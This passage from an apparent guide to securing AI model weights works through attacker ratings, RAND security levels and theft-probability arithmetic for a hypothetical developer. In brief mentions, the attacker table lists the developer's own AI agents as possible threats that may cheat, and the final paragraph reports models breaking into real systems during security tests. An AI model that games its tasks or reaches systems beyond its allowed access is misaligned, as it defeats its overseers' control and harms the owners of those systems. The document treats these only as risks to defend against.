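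Isolation would also slow research. Rosen said the extra friction in fine-tuning and improving models would have real economic costs and make the companies less competitive, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* ("Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences inadequate, high risk of intrusion by Chinese hackers"). She also thinks the companies need classified threat assessments and specialist help from the US government.

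Whether isolation is worth the delay depends on the chance of theft. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of a foreign rival, a theft would wipe out the whole lead, and isolation would delay the developer's next model by two and a half months.

| | Lead if nothing is stolen | Chance of theft | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without isolation, high risk | 12 months | 30% | 8.4 months |
| Without isolation, lower risk | 12 months | 15% | 10.2 months |
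| With isolation | 9.5 months | 5% | 9.0 months |

With these inputs, isolation is worthwhile if the chance of theft without it is above about 25 percent. People who oppose strict security because it would help China therefore need to argue both that security slows development and that theft is fairly unlikely. A purely commercial developer might reasonably use a different calculation, since it might not lose many customers if a foreign state committed the theft.

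A law requiring SL5 today would probably lead to false claims of compliance or stop most commercial work on the strongest models. The leading companies could probably meet an SL3 requirement that has outside testers try to steal a decoy file. Governments could add SL4 features to the rules for new buildings and pay for research into the missing SL5 equipment. These measures would leave the strongest models exposed to capable states for some years. A government unwilling to accept that risk would have to restrict the training of such models, because no security product available now would remove the risk.

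### An example with four targets

A hypothetical developer, based in a country at peace, has a model about a year behind the leaders' best. It owns one training site, rents inference servers in three regions from a cloud company, and runs a chatbot with 20 million users.

To fill in the table below, the developer rates each attacker's motive and ability separately as low, medium or high, then uses the lower of the two. A rival that badly wants the weights but has no hackers gets a low rating. The developer rates ability against the defences of an average technology company, as RAND does, because it hasn't yet decided what its own defences should be.

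| Attacker | Training cluster | Serving machines | Accounts and conversations | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs (OC1) | Low: can't get through the private network | Low: can only send requests | Medium: leaked passwords open a few accounts | Low: nothing to gain |
| Criminal groups (OC3) | Medium: could demand a ransom, but customer data pays better | Medium: chips are worth hijacking, but stolen keys are easier | High: keys, logins and records sell readily | Low: damage earns nothing |
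| Rival developers | Low: want the methods, but have no hackers or spies | Low: same lack of skills | High: can open false accounts for distillation | Low: no means to damage a site |
| States, routine operations (OC4) | Medium: able, but more interested in the leaders | Low: better models are available elsewhere | Medium: want a few people's conversations, but can infect those people's devices | Low: would risk retaliation for little gain |
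| States, top-priority operations (OC5) | Low: save their best teams for the leaders | Low: same reason | Low: a routine operation would be enough | Low: same risk of retaliation |
| Violent extremists | Low: can't get into the network | Medium: can rent tools to flood the service | Low: no interest in strangers' chats | Medium: can start a fire, but not destroy the site |
| Insiders | Medium: have access, but few have a reason to steal | Medium: some cloud engineers work near the weights | Medium: support staff see records, and some would take a bribe | Low: technicians could do great damage, but few would want to |
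| The developer's own AI agents | Medium: can run commands there, and some tasks may reward cheating | Low: no agents work there | Low: the support agent sees one account at a time | Low: no connection to power or cooling controls |

The developer then uses the ratings to decide which attackers each target must withstand. A single theft of weights cannot be undone, and a single arson attack could kill someone, so the cluster, the serving machines and the buildings must withstand every attacker rated medium or high. With 20 million users, some account thefts are certain, so the developer designs account defences against attackers rated high and limits the damage from the rest.

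For accounts and buildings, the level in the next table shows only how strong an attacker the defences must withstand, because RAND's measures for protecting weights would not be enough to protect them.

| Target | Attackers that set the level | Required level | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | States' routine operations | 4 | Narrow permissions for AI agents, saved copies of training runs elsewhere |
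| Serving machines | Criminal groups, insiders | 3 | Filters for floods of traffic, spare capacity in other regions |
| Accounts and conversations | Criminal groups, rival developers | 3 | Passkeys, spending limits on API keys, detection of distillation, short storage of chats |
| Buildings | Violent extremists | 2 | Guards, fire protection, distance between the fence and the generators |

The buildings get a 2 because a small group of arsonists has roughly the people and money of an OC2 operation, though not the hacking skills. The training cluster needs level 4, which Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly not reached, so this developer starts with a gap it can't close quickly. It could keep fewer copies of its weights and give fewer people access to them. The security team should report the remaining risk to the board, which should formally accept it.

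In a variant of this scenario, the model in training turns out to be better at AI research than any other model in the world, and the news leaks before anyone has copied the model to the serving machines.

| Cell that moves | Before | After | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups, training cluster | Medium | High | A state may pay a fortune for the weights |
| States' routine operations, training cluster | Medium | High | This developer is now a leader |
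| States' top-priority operations, training cluster | Low | High | The model is worth one of their few best teams |
| Insiders, training cluster | Medium | High | Bribes become much larger |
| States' top-priority operations, buildings | Low | Medium | A rival may want to stop the project, but still fears retaliation |

The other 27 cells stay the same. The required level for the training cluster rises from 4 to 5, which is not currently achievable. The buildings also face a level 5 attacker, and no private company can defend a building against a missile. The developer needs help from its government, backups at distant sites, and perhaps a delay before it finishes training the model.

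The chatbot's requirements don't change, because criminals want its users' accounts for the same reasons as before. If the developer spread its emergency budget evenly across the company, much of the money would go to systems whose risk hadn't changed.

The serving machines' ratings would change when the developer released the new model, because its weights would then be in three rented regions. The developer could serve it from one well-protected region at first or, as some developers already do, keep it for internal use. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The weights of such models also need protection, which developers may overlook when they have no product launch to prepare for.

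### Common faults

A single security level for the whole company is usually wrong for at least one system. If the example developer chose level 3, it would underprotect the training cluster. Level 4 might force support staff to work under rules designed for secret weights, and it would not make users with reused passwords any safer. RAND similarly argues that money spent on stopping one type of attack, such as malicious code, doesn't make up for a weak door or a bribed employee.

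Another fault is to guard the training site well and leave weaker copies of the same weights on serving machines. Suppose that the chance of theft in a year is 1 percent at the training site and 5 percent in each of three serving regions, and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is:

1 − 0.99 × 0.95³ ≈ 15.1 percent

Halving the risk at the training site lowers the total only to 14.7 percent, while halving it in each serving region lowers the total to 8.2 percent. A developer that has already secured its research cluster may therefore gain more from setting stricter rules for its cloud providers, or from using fewer regions, than from securing the cluster further. The list of copies should also include those held by partners who run the model on their own machines.

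IAPS describes several attacks as neglected because chip makers, equipment suppliers and data-centre operators each control only part of the defence. For example, a cable or cooling unit might pass through several companies before it reaches the data centre, and each can assume that another checked it.

Power and water have the same problem. The American Security Project reports that many of the water systems serving large groups of data centres have few IT staff and outdated control systems. CISA has separate protocols for water and information technology, but no federal body is responsible for the connection between the two. A developer that rents space in such a data centre may not know which utility supplies its cooling water, let alone whether an intruder has been inside that utility's network.

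Testing companies can also create shared risks. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. The outside company controlled the environment, but Anthropic had supplied models without their usual cyber safeguards, so either company could have prevented the break-ins by checking the environment's internet connection first. For each shared risk, the threat model should name one person at the developer who checks the other company's work, and the contract should require that company to tell that person about any break-in.
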